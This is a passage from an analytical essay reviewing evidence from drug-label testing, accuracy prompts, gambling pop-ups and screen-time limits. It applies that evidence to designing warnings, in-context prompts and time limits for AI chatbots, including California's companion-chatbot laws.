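A high comprehension score can still overstate how well people understand a label. In a study of the label for omeprazole, a heartburn drug, 90% of people gave an acceptable answer when asked about someone taking a medicine that interacts with it, saying that the person shouldn't use omeprazole or should ask a doctor. When researchers substituted Prozac, which the label didn't mention, more than half still gave one of those answers. Some of the apparent comprehension may have been a habit of playing safe in a test.

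The second study is about self-selection, meaning a person's decision whether a drug is right for them. Participants consider their own health and answer an open question such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" Researchers compare the answers with each person's medical details. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts the results like this:

| | Drug is appropriate | Drug is not appropriate |
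| --- | --- | --- |
| Person chooses it | A (correct) | B (incorrect) |
| Person rejects it | C (incorrect) | D (correct) |

Researchers use almost the same table to measure reliance on AI. B/(B + D), the share of unsuitable people who choose the drug, corresponds to overreliance, and C/(A + C), the share of suitable people who reject it, corresponds to underreliance. The FDA suggests three possible main measures: the share of all decisions that are correct, the share of choosers who are right to choose the drug, and the share of unsuitable people who reject it. None of the three shows separately how many suitable people reject the drug. That may be reasonable for a regulator worried about dangerous use, but anyone testing an AI warning would also need to measure underreliance.

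The third is an actual use study, in which people decide whether to buy the drug and then use it at home, often keeping a diary. It is the closest of the three to ordinary life, and its results can be much worse than those of a comprehension study. For omeprazole, Catlin and Brass report that 95% of people in a comprehension study understood that the dose was one tablet and 91% that they should take it for 14 days in a row. In an actual use study, 19% did not meet all six conditions for choosing the drug and 21% did not follow the recommended course.

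The contrast was greater for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. More than 90% of people understood individual facts such as what it treats and how often to take it. But of 209 people in an actual use study who thought they could start taking it immediately, only three (1%) met every condition on the label. They had to consider their age, cholesterol level, medical history and other medicines together, and an error on any one counted as a failure. Many such errors do little harm, so the 1% figure overstates the danger. Still, people can understand each fact on a label and fail to combine them correctly when deciding whether to take a drug.

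Al-Faruque (2026), in *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs*, reports that the Consumer Health Products Association, a drug industry group, considers these requirements unclear and overly burdensome. The group has an obvious interest in easier approval, but it makes a good point that the FDA should compare nonprescription use with patients' actual use of prescribed drugs, which is also imperfect.

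### Applying the three steps to an AI warning

Suppose Air Canada wanted to put this notice beside its chatbot: "This chatbot gets about 1 in 20 refund questions wrong. Read the fare rules before you buy." The figure is invented, but the airline could measure a real one by asking the chatbot refund questions and checking its answers.

A comprehension study would show the notice to travellers, including weak readers, and ask what someone in Moffatt's position should do. It should also ask about something the notice doesn't cover, such as what time check-in opens. If most people said they would distrust the answer to that question too, the notice would be making them suspicious of answers in general.

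In the second step, people planning real trips would receive a mix of correct answers and planted errors, and decide which to act on and which to check. Researchers could then measure overreliance and underreliance together. The last step would take place on the live website, where the airline could record how many customers opened the fare rules and how many bought the right ticket.

The comparison with medicines fails at the second step, where readers have to recognise that a warning applies to them. A diabetic who reads "do not use if you have diabetes" usually knows that it applies to her, but Moffatt couldn't have known that a warning about errors applied to the answer about late claims. At most, a notice can name recognisable kinds of question on which errors are common. It may also go out of date when the company changes the model, while a tablet stays the same.

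Even for medicines, the FDA no longer assumes that a good label is always enough. Under a rule that took effect in January 2025 (FDA, 2024), a company may sell some drugs without a prescription only if it adds a condition beyond the label to make sure that people choose or use them correctly.

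## The case for interrupting people as they decide: social media prompts and gambling messages

Supporters of in-context prompts think that people often know about a risk, perhaps from a label, but aren't thinking about it when they act. On this view, a message's timing matters more than its content. Roadside signs that show drivers their own speed rely on the same idea, since most drivers who pass them already know the limit.

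Interrupting people as they decide suits AI because most people already know that chatbots make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from social media and gambling, where companies can show a message to some users and measure what they do next.

### Accuracy prompts

Research on false news shows most clearly that people can know something and fail to use it. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 news stories taken from social media, half of them true and half false. Some people judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was willing to consider sharing true headlines only six points more often than false ones. One false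 headline was about the arrest of 500 "migrant caravaners" wearing suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

People may share false headlines because they believe them, because they care about something else more than accuracy, or because they aren't thinking about accuracy. To separate these explanations, Pennycook and colleagues had some of 710 people judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. Inattention was the cause if people no longer wanted to share a false headline once they had judged it. Those who still wanted to share it either believed it or didn't mind that it was false. By this reckoning, inattention explained 51% of the willingness to share false headlines, mistaken belief 33% and other priorities 16%.

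Most accuracy prompts are much lighter than this. People typically rate the accuracy of one neutral headline, then say which of about two dozen others they would share. Pennycook and colleagues also tried a light prompt on Twitter (now X), with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The researchers sent each user a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. They staggered the messages, so users still waiting for one served as the comparison. Over the next 24 hours, users who had received a message shared news from better-rated sources. This evidence is valuable because the users were making real decisions on their own accounts, but it covers only one day and relies on ratings of whole websites, not individual stories.

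*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled all 20 survey experiments that the researchers' group had run on such prompts between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. It included the unpublished experiments, so it didn't leave out disappointing results. The table shows people's average willingness to share, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

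| | No prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False headlines | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| True headlines | 39.6 | 40.4 |

The prompts widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by about 72%, from a starting gap of only about five points. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about three points, or 10%, and the small rise for true headlines could be chance. The effect is small, but the drop was limited to false headlines, and an AI warning needs to be similarly selective.

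The prompts had the largest effect on headlines that people found implausible. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it was 0.77, and Pennycook and Rand accept that a prompt can't help people who are unable to tell true from false. This seriously limits how much prompts can help AI users, because many chatbot errors look as plausible as the one Moffatt received.

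These experiments are also weaker evidence about timing than they may seem, because a question about an unrelated headline, asked before two dozen decisions, is barely an in-context prompt. Asking about each headline just before the decision comes much closer, and seems to have cut willingness to share false headlines by about half, compared with 10% for the lighter prompts. This comparison favours the view that timing matters, but it is rough because the stronger version also asked many more questions. That version would also be hard to use on social media, since few users would put up with a question before every post.

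### A disputed replication

The light prompt's effect has sometimes been hard to reproduce. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a 2020 study led by Pennycook, reported that rating one headline nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false news about the virus. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment with 701 Americans in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021) and found no significant effect (p = 0.67). Following the replication project's rules, they recruited another 882 people and found an effect about half the size of the original in the combined group of 1,583 (p = 0.017). They didn't correct this second p-value for having tested the data twice, which raises the risk of a false positive.

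The teams also differ over what the prompt does. The original researchers had preregistered a prediction that it would make people less willing to share false headlines. Instead, it made people more willing to share true ones, and Roozenbeek and colleagues criticise the published article for not mentioning the original prediction. Their own replication, however, found that people became less willing to share false headlines, as did the later pooled analysis.

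Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties was not significant. Party made no significant difference in the more representative samples in Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis. The two studies' conclusions about attention conflict more directly. Pennycook and Rand found no significant effect among the third of people who failed most of the attention checks, but in Roozenbeek and colleagues' replication the effect disappeared among the most attentive people, though that may be chance.

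Light accuracy prompts probably have a real but small effect, and it isn't clear how long it lasts. Roozenbeek and colleagues found some signs that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines. Pennycook and Rand also found a somewhat larger effect on the first four headlines, but it persisted to the end of the session. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), they call for more work on whether the effect persists and whether people get used to the prompts.

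### Prompts before posting

*Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports an experiment in which Twitter showed some people who were about to post an offensive tweet a prompt asking them to reconsider. They cancelled the tweet 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time, so about seven in ten tweets went out unchanged. Only 37% of the revisions made the tweet less offensive, so about eight of every 100 prompts led to a milder tweet.

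People in the prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall. This is the better measure of the prompt's effect, because some people cancel or soften tweets without a prompt. The proportion of offensive replies to the tweets in question also fell by 6%, so the benefit extended slightly beyond the people who saw the prompt.

Twitter could show this prompt only because it could detect tweets that were likely to be offensive. An accuracy prompt doesn't require detection, since users judge for themselves what is true. A chatbot company can likewise either prompt everyone before they use an answer, or build a system to detect suspicious answers and show the prompt only for those.

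In 2020 Twitter also tried asking people who were about to share an article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. Of all the social media prompts, this one is most like asking a chatbot user to check a source. But people may open an article without reading it, or read a false article and share it anyway.

### A pause before opening an app

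The phone app one sec intervenes earlier, when people try to open an app they have decided to use less. It shows an animation, six seconds long by default, and then lets them continue or turn back. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) builds on a six-week study of 280 new users, who turned back on 36% of their attempts. By the end, they were also trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57%. However, the users had all chosen to install one sec, and the 57% comes from comparing them with themselves, so some might have cut down anyway.

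The same researchers then ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the app mattered. Participants chose whether to watch social media videos, and the researchers tested a delay, a message encouraging them to think, and an option to turn back. The option to turn back reduced watching the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message did not. Participants seem to have needed a convenient way to stop more than a reason to stop, so a well-worded, well-timed message may not be enough.

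Haliburton and colleagues, who include the app's developer, then examined an average of 13 weeks of records from 1,039 existing users. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The share of attempts on which people turned back also fell over time. Some users said they now opened the apps only when they had a purpose, so they had less reason to turn back. Another had got used to the wait, which "doesn't stop me as much as it did at the start". The records can't show which explanation is more common. They also exclude people who had already stopped using one sec, so the results probably look better than they would for everyone who tries it.

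A randomized trial of a similar app, Wellspent, gives some reassurance. Users choose a time limit, and when they reach it, a full-screen message lets them quit or continue. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, people with the app spent less time than a control group on the social media apps that troubled them most. The app did not significantly improve their scores for problematic social media use or their confidence that they could control their use. The trial followed only 70 people for three weeks.

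### After 1,000 slot games

Gambling offers a harder test, because most players who see a message haven't asked for help stopping. In 2011 an online gambling company began showing a pop-up to anyone who had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. The pop-up gave the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue. In a sample of 400,000 sessions from before the change, five ended at exactly 1,000 games, compared with 45 in a similar sample from afterwards. Despite this ninefold increase, well under 1% of the several thousand sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there.

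Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, describe that result and report their attempt to improve the message. Their new message told players that few people play more than 1,000 games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that a break often helps. They compared 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change with 800,000 from the three months after. Players stopped at once in 75 of 11,232 long sessions (0.67%) with the old message and in 169 of 11,878 (about 1.4%) with the new one.

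The new wording doubled the share of people who stopped, but about 98.6% still carried on. About eight more people stopped per 1,000 long sessions than with the old message.

The pop-ups almost certainly caused these players to stop. Similar numbers of sessions ended just before and just after 1,000 games, with a sharp spike at exactly 1,000. Whether the better wording caused the doubling is less clear, because Auer and Griffiths compared two periods and did not assign players to messages at random. They also changed several things about the text at once, so they can't tell which sentence had the effect. Most players who stopped for the new pop-up also ignored it at least once.

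Both messages appeared after the same number of games, so timing alone doesn't explain why one worked better than the other. Few gambling studies have tested timing directly, and their results conflict. Auer and Griffiths cite a study in which a message after 60 minutes worked better than one after 15, 30 or 45. In another, showing the message after 30 minutes instead of 60 made no difference to whether people stopped.

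### Generic and personal messages

The most encouraging result for personal messages comes from a very small experiment. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) gave 45 students £1,000 each in play money for a computer roulette game rigged so that everyone lost. A message appeared at four points in the game, and the student could then bet up to £100. One group saw how much of the £1,000 they had spent, another saw "Gambling is a Financially Risky Activity", and the third was just told to press OK.

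| Message | Average total of the four bets |
| --- | --- |
| Amount the player had spent | £150 |
| General warning about risk | £235 |
| "Press OK to Continue" | £306 |

Students who were shown how much they had spent bet significantly less than students in either of the other groups. Bets did not differ significantly between students who saw a general warning and those who saw a message with no warning, but with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The students had no money of their own at stake, and McGivern and colleagues recorded only the bets placed right after the messages, whereas a player in a real casino can make up for a smaller bet on the next one.

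*Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) reports a more realistic trial in France. People came to a hospital laboratory and gambled on their favourite websites with their own money. Each saw four pop-ups. One group read facts about gambling ("Play only with the money you can lose"), another read questions about themselves ("Have you spent more money than you intended?"), and a control group saw blank pop-ups. Among the 58 people analysed, those who saw either kind of message did not differ significantly from the control group in how much money they wagered or how long they gambled during the session.

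Of those who saw messages, 83% said the pop-ups had little or no effect on how they gambled, more than half found them disturbing, and some associated them with advertisements. The questions were easier to remember than the facts, with 77% of people correctly recalling one question, compared with 35% for the facts. But remembering a question didn't make people gamble less that day. Two weeks later, sports and horse-racing bettors who had seen the questions had spent less time gambling than the control group. This was one of many comparisons in a small trial, so it may be a fluke.

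The French trial didn't test whether interrupting people works, because the control group's blank pop-ups also stopped the game. It tested only the effect of the text on the pop-ups, so it isn't strong evidence against interrupting people. The personal questions also didn't tell players anything about their own gambling. Players could easily answer no to "Have you spent more money than you intended?", whereas the roulette students had the figure in front of them.

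Industry slogans are even more general. In Britain, Philip Newall and colleagues tested two of them, "When the fun stops, stop" and "Take time to think", in randomized online experiments and found no benefit from either. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, cite an argument that such messages may be "dark nudges" that encourage gambling while adding to gamblers' shame. They also doubt that companies that profit from heavy gambling can be trusted to design messages against it.

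Riley and colleagues reviewed 55 studies published between January 2015 and July 2022, and judged the evidence on generic pop-ups "mixed and inconclusive". In one laboratory study, pop-ups that asked gamblers to reflect on their play were followed by larger bets. The reviewers found some evidence that personal feedback reduces gambling, though not always. In another experiment, players of a simulated slot machine guessed how much they had spent and then saw the real figure. Their estimates became more accurate, but they played just as long and spent as much.

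The largest randomized test of personal feedback among these studies is hard to interpret. In *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, Auer and Griffiths (2016) randomly divided 17,452 customers of Norway's Norsk Tipping into six groups. Some saw how much they had lost in the past month, with or without the average customer's losses for comparison. Others got only a recommendation to use tools such as spending limits, and one group got nothing. Over the following week, gambling, measured by how much people could expect to lose on their bets, fell by a median of 42% among those who received any message and 36% in the control group.

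The six-point difference is statistically significant but may not be due to the messages. Only 5,528 of those selected agreed to take part, and people who agree to read about their losses may be more willing to cut down than the control group, who weren't given that choice. Auer and Griffiths also had to estimate "before" and "after" for the control group from every day its members gambled, because they had no message to mark a starting point. The kinds of message did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that a personal figure works better than a general recommendation.

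### A live decision, a personal fact and an easy way out

The more successful prompts tend to appear while people are still deciding, before they send a tweet, open an app or place their next bet. Several also include a fact about the person's own behavior, such as the number of games played or the amount spent. They also make stopping as easy as continuing, usually with a button.

These features are not enough by themselves, since the slot-machine pop-up had all three and nearly everyone kept playing. Users of one sec turned back about a third of the time. The obvious difference is that they had installed the app because they wanted to use their phones less, while the gamblers had sat down to gamble. A prompt at the right moment seems to help people do what they already want to do, and it has much less effect on people who want something else.

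Messages may work even when they don't interrupt a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a Norwegian trial in which researchers sampled the top 5% of a gambling company's customers by spending, and phoned or wrote to some of them about their gambling. Both those phoned and those sent letters cut down more than customers who weren't contacted, and the difference was still there a year later. A letter may help because people can read it calmly when they aren't playing. So the claim that timing matters more than content is too strong. The two slot-machine messages and the roulette experiment suggest that content matters a good deal even when the timing is the same.

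### The equivalent moment in a chatbot

A wrong answer does little harm until someone uses it. For a chatbot user, the closest thing to placing a bet is copying the answer into a document, sending it to someone or acting on it. Most chatbot users presumably want correct answers, so they are more like one sec's users than like the gamblers. They also want to be quick, and a prompt that takes long to deal with slows them down.

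Air Canada ran both the chatbot and the checkout where Moffatt paid, so it could have linked the two. If a customer had just asked about bereavement fares and was about to pay full price, the checkout might have shown a message that the airline doesn't accept bereavement claims after travel, with one button to open the fare rules and another to continue. The customer would have seen a fact about their own purchase before paying, with an easy way to check it. The message would also have corrected the chatbot's mistake even if nobody had noticed it.

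Most chatbot companies can't see when a user decides to act on an answer. They can see when someone presses the copy button, but people copy poems and recipes as well as drug doses, and many act on an answer without copying anything. Sending is a clearer signal. If an assistant drafts an email and the user has to press "send", the company knows exactly when the user decides, and it could offer "save as draft" beside the send button.

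Choosing a fact to show is harder for a chatbot company than for a gambling company. A gambling company knows exactly how much a player has lost, but a chatbot company usually doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. If it did, correcting them would be better than showing a warning. It may, however, know what the user has done. Someone about to send a client a summary of a tax rule could see "You haven't opened either of the sources for this answer", with links to both. The message would be true whether or not the summary was correct, and the user could check the summary by following the links.

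Users would soon find it a nuisance if a prompt appeared every time they copied or sent an answer. Most of the prompts would appear when the answer was correct, and users might come to treat them like advertisements, as the French gamblers did with theirs. Twitter limited its prompt to tweets that seemed offensive. A chatbot company could similarly limit its prompts to answers about money, medicine or law, and to actions that are hard to undo, such as paying for a ticket.

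## The case for limits on time and spending: gambling, screen time and chatbots

Nearly everyone who saw the slot-machine pop-up after 1,000 games kept playing. Advocates of limits conclude that messages are too weak to counter products built to hold people's attention, so companies or the law should cap use itself. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made this case in September 2026 when he signed a set of bills to protect children online. He said parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of the bills, SB 1119, limits the time children can spend with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, mentor or partner. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, argues in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026)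 that these chatbots hold young people's attention "at the expense of their real-world relationships".

Limits also have a basis in psychology. People seem to make better decisions about spending before they start gambling than during a game, and a limit holds them to the earlier decision. The evidence doesn't show that limits work better the harder they are to escape, although this reasoning implies that they should.

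### Limits people set for themselves

Gambling websites often let customers cap their own deposits. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether inviting customers to set a cap reduces their losses. A website run from Finland's Åland Islands randomly divided new customers into four groups. Three groups saw an invitation to set a deposit limit, at different points, and customers in the fourth had to find the setting themselves. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 people who mainly played slots.

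| Invitation | Set a limit | Lost money overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% | 79.2% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 79.1% |
| Before first deposit | 38.8% | 80.5% |
| After first deposit | 21.9% | 77.5% |

The invitations led many more people to set limits, but did not significantly change how many people lost money or how much they lost. There was also no effect among the most active tenth of players, whose typical loss was about 20 times that of the whole sample.

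The limits were lenient, since customers chose the amount, typically €50 a week, and could raise or remove the limit with seven days' notice. Of the invited customers who set a limit, about half reached it at least once and about a third raised or removed it. More than a quarter of all customers never came back after their first day of gambling, so a limit could have little effect on them.

The trial was also a better test of the invitations than of the limits themselves. About 35% of invited customers set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those not invited. If a limit cut a person's losses by 10%, average losses would have been only about 3% lower in the invited groups, a difference the trial could easily have missed.

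Simply comparing people who set limits with people who don't would be misleading. Among customers who weren't invited to set a limit, those who set one and kept it lost more than those who set none, probably because heavy gamblers are more likely to seek one out. Among those invited at registration, customers who set a limit and kept it lost less, perhaps because cautious people are more likely to accept. Riley and colleagues describe an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which heavy gamblers who set a deposit limit cut their spending more than those who didn't. Only 1.31% of the gamblers set one, so those who did may have been unusually determined to cut down.

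Few people set limits unless someone asks them at the right time. In an Australian trial that Riley and colleagues also review, Heirene and Gainsbury sent messages about deposit limits to about 25,000 customers of betting websites. Only 0.71% of those who received a message set a limit, though that was about nine times the rate among those who didn't receive one (0.08%). The Finnish website got a far larger share of customers to set limits by requiring them to enter an amount or tick a box to choose later when they registered.

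A conversation can also help. In the Norwegian trial in which a gambling company contacted its biggest spenders, those who got a phone call more often lowered their loss limits over the next year than those who got a letter or no contact. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that expected losses fell by 30% after calls, 13% after letters and 7% with no contact. However, the calls covered much more than limits, so the larger drop can't be attributed entirely to limits.

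Voluntary limits have done better on phones. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomized experiment with about 2,000 US adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some of them could also use it to set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. Over 12 weeks, the group that could set limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) than the control group on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

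The economists also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks. A temporary reduction seems to weaken the habit, so even a short-lived cap might have a lasting benefit.

The phone users probably wanted to stop more than the gamblers did. They had agreed to join a study of their own phone use, while the Finnish customers had just opened an account to gamble. One sec's users probably also wanted to stop more than the slot players did. The phone limits also applied to every app a person chose, whereas a gambler who reached the deposit limit on one website could gamble on another.

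### Limits switched on by default

A default limit applies even to people who would never look for the setting. In 2023 TikTok gave every user under 18 a default daily limit of 60 minutes, but teenagers who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching.

Internal TikTok documents, quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit against the company and reported by NPR in October 2024, suggest that the limit barely reduced the time teenagers spent on the app. Their use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 with the tool. According to the filing, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context. The usage figures came from TikTok itself, though Kentucky had reason to choose the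 most damaging passages.

TikTok's tool was closer to a break reminder than a time limit, since teenagers could dismiss it themselves in a few seconds. Many must have dismissed it, because average use stayed far above an hour. Unlike the adults in the phone experiment, the teenagers had not chosen their limits. A default solves the problem of low uptake, but it also applies to many people who don't want to stop, and they will bypass it if doing so is easy.

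### Limits that users can't switch off

Norway has some of the strictest gambling limits in Europe. Customers of Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, can't lose more than 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) a month across all its games, or more than 10,000 kroner on its online casino, bingo and scratch cards, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. The website also locks them out for 90 seconds after about an hour of continuous play.

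A cap on losses prevents customers from losing more than the limit with one company, but they may gamble elsewhere. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey by Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, conducted soon after the overall monthly cap took effect. Four-fifths of them liked the cap, and very few said they had played with other operators after reaching it. But the survey may have undercounted those who switched, because gamblers who had left for another company were less likely to answer. A review by Delfabbro and King, cited in the same article, concluded that mandatory limits might be the only effective way to reduce the harm from excessive gambling, but warned that high-risk gamblers might move to less regulated operators.

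Norway can impose such a cap because Norsk Tipping controls most of the market and each customer has a personal account. *Limit-setting in online gambling* found only two other European countries, Finland and Germany, with limits that apply across the whole system. Germany has many competing companies, so its €1,000 monthly limit on sports betting deposits applies across all licensed operators. Belgium's €200 weekly limit applies to each website separately, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. A Belgian with accounts on five websites could therefore deposit €1,000 a week.

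Even physical distance doesn't always stop people from switching. Riley and colleagues describe gamblers banned from casinos, many of whom visited casinos in neighbouring jurisdictions during the ban.

The level of a cap matters as much as how binding it is. In *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008) examined two years of records for 47,000 customers of bwin, a betting company that capped deposits. Only 160 people (0.3%) ever exceeded the limits. They placed more and larger bets than other customers, so the caps did identify heavy gamblers, but these customers' gambling was slightly worse afterwards. A cap this high doesn't affect most people, which may be sensible, but it can't do much for someone whose gambling is harmful below it.

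A different drawback of forced breaks is that they may increase the urge to keep gambling. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes an experiment in which 141 students played computer blackjack and had to take breaks of different lengths. Those with the longer break reported a stronger craving to continue. Setting a time limit beforehand looked more promising in another small laboratory study. Everyone the researchers prompted to set a limit did so, compared with one of the 23 others, and the prompted group played for less time. But the participants were low-risk gamblers in a virtual casino and couldn't switch to a competing website.

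China has applied the strictest time limits to children who play online games. Under rules issued in 2019, people under 18 could play for up to 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, and could not play at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules began as before. The team had decided in advance that an increase smaller than a doubling would not matter in practice, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed.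 An analysis of the 2021 rules gave a similar result.

This is a striking result for a national law, but it is weaker evidence about children than it first appears, because the data didn't identify players' ages. If minors owned only a small share of the accounts, their play could have fallen sharply without noticeably changing the total. Some minors also evaded the rules by playing on an adult's account, which would leave heavy play in the data unchanged. The games company Tencent began using facial recognition in 2021 to catch children doing this at night. Zendle and colleagues couldn't separate the children who obeyed the limits from those who evaded them, or either group from the adults. Their study does show that a strict law can fail to produce a visible fall in heavy use.

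### What chatbot laws require

Most chatbot laws so far require reminders, which are far weaker than Norway's caps or China's game rules. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws 12 US states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but only some require repeated notices.

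The table compares what New York and California require about time.

| Law | Who it covers | Requirement | In force from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's companion law | All users | A notice at least every three hours that the user is not communicating with a human | November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | January 2026 |
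| California's SB 1119 | Users under 18 | A limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change | July 1, 2027 |

New York's notice may correct the false belief that a chatbot is human, but it doesn't suggest stopping, and people who know they are talking to software can still talk to it all evening. California's SB 243 requires a reminder for minors to take a break, but only after three hours of continuing use. A teenager who chats for 20 minutes at a time, ten times a day, would presumably never see it. A bill on the Georgia General Assembly website would require hourly reminders for minors, but these would only have to say that the chatbot is AI.

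SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, goes much further. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported it.

The wording of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, makes the limits fairly hard to avoid with a single chatbot. The one-hour and two-hour limits are defaults. Parents can raise or lower them, or block a child under 16 altogether. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the defaults stay in place. This is the main difference from TikTok's limit, which teenagers could dismiss themselves. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, so some adults may also be limited to two hours.

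Children will have ways around the daily limit. It covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls, so a child could use up two hours with one company and then start again with another, much as Belgian gamblers can open a second account. The law also relies heavily on age information from the phone's operating system or app store, and a child who borrows a parent's phone may look like an adult, as China's young gamers did on borrowed accounts.

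SB 1119 deletes the three-hour break reminder that SB 243 requires for minors, and it does not delay that deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so the reminder seems set to end in January 2027, six months before the new limits begin.

In China, measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 required a pop-up suggesting, but not forcing, a pause after two hours of continuous use. Unlike California's break reminder, the pop-up would have applied to adults as well as children. The draft also included a mode for minors in which guardians could limit how long a child used the service.

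### Companies' own reminders

Some companies introduced break reminders before any law required them. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in December 2024 that it would notify people who had been on the service for an hour. OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to ChatGPT in August 2025. Neither announcement included a test of whether the reminders shortened sessions, and there seems to be no published evaluation since.

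The companies could easily test the reminder by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how long each half chats over the following weeks. Until one of them publishes such a test, the best evidence comes from similar messages. The slot-machine pop-up stopped about 1% of long sessions, and TikTok's prompt reduced daily use by about 1%. A reminder might work better for chatbot users who already want to cut down, as phone limits did, but the companies show it to everyone.

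Character.AI later concluded that reminders were not enough for children. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November, and would limit these chats to two hours a day until then. California's lawmakers later chose the same two-hour limit as a lasting default.

### Does less time mean less dependence?

The largest experiment on this question comes from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier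 and more emotionally dependent on it, socialized less with other people and reported more compulsive use.

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes, so these findings are weaker evidence for time limits than they are often taken to be. Longer conversations may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have talked for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores near the start of the study, which helps, but an unhappy month at work could still have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. The trial also didn't include a group that used no chatbot. Researchers would have to give a limit to some people at random to learn whether it reduces dependence.

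The randomized parts of the trial suggest that harm doesn't depend only on time spent. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people who used text, yet the voice group was less emotionally dependent once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment makes the result harder to interpret, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer, but the result at least doesn't fit a simple rule that every extra minute does the same harm.

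Participants' chatbot use was also far below the levels the new laws target. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. Even that is well under California's two-hour limit, so the trial can't show that two hours is the right limit. Daily averages can hide a few long sessions, and teenagers devoted to a companion chatbot may behave very differently from adults in a study.

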